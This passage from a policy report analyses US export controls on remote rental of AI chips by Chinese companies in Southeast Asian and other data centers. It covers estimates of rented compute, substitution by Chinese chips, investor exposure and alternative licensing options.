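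China can also retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China responded to this, and to US tariffs, by restricting exports of rare earths. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which US arms makers need. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), the two governments then agreed to a truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

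### The case for restriction

A customer that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia keeps the model, even though the chips stay there. Closing the customer's account afterward doesn't undo the training, but it has some effect because the developer still needs chips to run the model for its users. However, the government has to know whose account to close, and an investigation as long as the one into Megaspeed would end well after the training did.

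Resellers also weaken the argument that rentals are easy to monitor. In the invented Malaysian case, the Owner's records list only a Philippine company, so US intelligence would learn little about Chinese AI from them.

Supporters of restriction also say a ban on selling chips achieves little if the same buyers can rent them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this argument in a February letter to Senate leaders, which was also signed by people from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. They cited Tencent's access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider, and rentals by iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations.

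The letter also warns of military use. It cites a CSET study of AI contracts with the Chinese military, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. The study shows that civilian companies sell AI to the military, but not that they developed that AI on rented chips.

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls for banning such access and for cloud providers to check their customers. Interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation welcomes the November rule but says everything depends on enforcement.

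Both sides claim that their policy gives Washington more leverage. Tan reports the view that closing the rental market would make licenses to buy chips more valuable to China, so the United States could ask for more in return. That argument holds only if China wants to buy the chips. Beijing has been withholding approval for large imports of Nvidia's H200, and about 600,000 of these chips are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware. Open rental may be part of the reason, because it lets Beijing reserve the home market for Chinese chipmakers while Chinese AI companies train on better chips abroad.

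The US government has weakened its own case for restricting remote access by allowing some H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls, but also says the H200 policy creates ambiguity and gives China more high-end chips.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants to slow China for a different reason. He argues that democracies can slow their own AI development for safety only by as much as their lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and no one had a clear answer. Without an answer, the argument can justify almost any restriction that slows China.

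### How much Chinese companies depend on renting

Several researchers have estimated how much computing power Chinese companies rent, measured as an equivalent number of H100s.

| Estimate | Rented, in H100 equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 | About 38 percent |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | About 1 million | 23 percent |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 2.8 million | 32 percent |
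| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20 percent |

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) is usually quoted as estimating that renting adds 60 percent to the compute China owns, which makes rented compute about 38 percent of the total. IAPS repeats this estimate as a minimum. Garcia Herrero's article and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* use figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants tighter limits on rentals. ChinaTalk put the share above a third in April but later rebuilt its model, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Chinese companies now rent less.

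Rented chips matter more for training than these shares suggest, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips. But he made the claim in a social media post, which is weaker evidence than a contract or a server log.

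ChinaTalk also modeled how long the rule would delay China's growth in computing power. Every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops would add a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping a little over half of the rented capacity. The largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop, which depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many customers remain hidden.

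A country that falls behind in computing power doesn't fall equally far behind in AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. It attributes the small gap to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. Restricting rentals would do little to stop distillation, although Chinese companies would still need chips to serve the distilled models to many users.

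### Can Chinese chips replace the rented ones?

In the short term, mostly not. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, at 55 to 75 percent below the H100. It would take between 2.2 and 4 of them to replace each H100, so replacing all 1.2 million rented H100 equivalents would take:

1.2 million × 2.2 ≈ 2.6 million chips

1.2 million × 4 = 4.8 million chips

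China's supply of its own AI chips in 2026 is at most 3.5 million, and demand already exceeds it. About a million of those chips are made in factories abroad. The November rule also tightened controls on these factories, and TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese customers, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese chipmakers that already sell everything they can produce may be able to raise prices immediately, but they can't quickly replace the rented capacity.

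The longer-term evidence only partly supports Castro. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that Chinese chips will account for nearly 90 percent of AI chip sales in China this year, up from 45 percent in 2025. TrendForce attributes the change to Beijing's policies as well as US controls, and it happened while Chinese companies could still rent compute abroad. Leaving the rental market alone would therefore probably not have kept Chinese buyers with Nvidia.

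A large share of the home market also doesn't make Chinese chips competitive abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei to remain behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade even if Huawei meets its own targets. Epoch estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. Tan accepts that Chinese suppliers have few chips to export for now, but worries that Southeast Asian data centers will turn to them later.

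Economist Haishi Li expects the rule both to slow innovation by Chinese AI companies and to give Chinese chipmakers "the whole Chinese market" (quoted in Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia but that Chinese chipmakers could begin to meet more of the demand in 2027.

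Some of the demand goes to weaker Nvidia products that US law allows. Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. They have also ordered over 6 million of the new RTX Pro 5500, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. That card is much weaker than a B300, which has 5.7 times the memory bandwidth.

The best AI chips are so scarce in China that a B300 rack, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, reportedly sold on the black market there for $2.8 million in October 2026. Closing the rental market gives Chinese companies another reason to pay such prices, and the $2.2 million difference is a strong incentive to smuggle. These prices predate the rule, so researchers can use them as a baseline for measuring its effect. If the rule cuts supply substantially, the price in China should rise unless more smuggling or legal imports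 replace the lost supply.

### Who would lose money?

Nvidia earns money from every chip, but the data center operators that rent out computing power are a more mixed group. This complicates the argument, often made by supporters of open rental, that the revenue goes to American and allied companies. Garcia Herrero finds that US private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest data center operators. The two biggest, Bridge and DayOne, have ties to China mainly through ByteDance. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company that has a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance.

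Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. The share is above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. Across all four countries, it would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Local banks also have a lot at stake, since they provided 31 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centers since 2023, more than European or Chinese banks.

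These figures measure exposure rather than losses. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at CGS International, expects AI investment to slow into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand. But local companies and governments also need data centers, and American cloud companies may take over some of the space. No one appears to have measured the rule's effect on rents, imports or Chinese AI development yet. Data centers with existing Chinese customers have until February 17 to get licenses.

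### Between a ban and no rule

The United States could also allow some rentals to restricted companies, or allow all of them and require reports. The table shows how each option would apply to the hypothetical Malaysian cluster of a thousand H100s.

| Option | If the Reseller names the Parent | If the Reseller hides the Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | The rental ends | The rental continues |
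| License above a threshold | BIS decides | The rental continues without a license |
| Approved operators only | The rental ends unless the Owner has approval | The rental may continue |
| Reports, but no prohibition | The rental continues and BIS learns the name | The rental continues and BIS gets the wrong name |
| Limits on training only | The Parent may run its chatbot but not train the model | The Subsidiary can claim to be running a chatbot |

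BIS chose a license threshold, under which the Owner can count the chips itself and depends on the Reseller only for the user's identity. Tan suggests scrutinizing only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, which would mean a much higher limit than 758 H100s. His example of a modest renter is INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He thinks these were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. If the chips were B200s, they had about seven times the computing power that the rule allows without a license.

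A higher limit would spare such customers but make large rentals easier to split. A restricted company now needs 14 unconnected data centers to rent 10,000 H100s without a license, but would need only two if the limit were 5,000 chips. The low limit may not create much paperwork, because BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year.

BIS could instead let only approved operators rent to restricted companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar system for chip imports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) reports that most countries could have imported only about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips in total from 2025 to 2027, but could have imported more through operators approved by the US government. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the security and other conditions attached to approval.

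BIS could make approval conditional on a ban on resale, or on the right to inspect resellers' records. It would then rely less on resellers and more on a few operators it can audit. But a restricted company could still use an unapproved operator by posing as a permitted customer, unless that operator also checked its resellers. The approved companies would probably be mostly American, which would deepen the resentment in Malaysia and Brazil.

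Requiring resellers to report their customers, without prohibiting remote access, would give the government better information than it has now. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says this basic question is still unanswered, and estimates of rented capacity alone range from 670,000 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents. This option depends almost entirely on resellers telling the truth, but it gives them the least reason to lie, because they could name a Chinese customer and still keep the contract. Customers might still hide their identities if they thought the reports would later lead to a ban.

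Restricting remote access only for training AI models would protect ordinary business use. In May 2025 BIS treated training AI models for companies based in China as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, but it did not ban all rentals to those companies. *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), a Blaze Media opinion column, argues for a similar distinction, with licensing when a customer gains a lasting advanced capability and a presumption of access when the customer only uses a monitored service.

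But the Owner would have to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is, and usage data can't always show that. The exception for recommender systems already poses this problem. According to ChinaTalk, McGuire warns that the exception could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS interprets it broadly.

The November rule still lets Chinese companies rent compute inside the United States, which comes closest to the policy of letting them rent while the government watches. Tan thinks they have mostly preferred to rent in other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. He would close both routes together, because restricting only foreign rentals encourages Chinese companies to move to American data centers. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this gap too.
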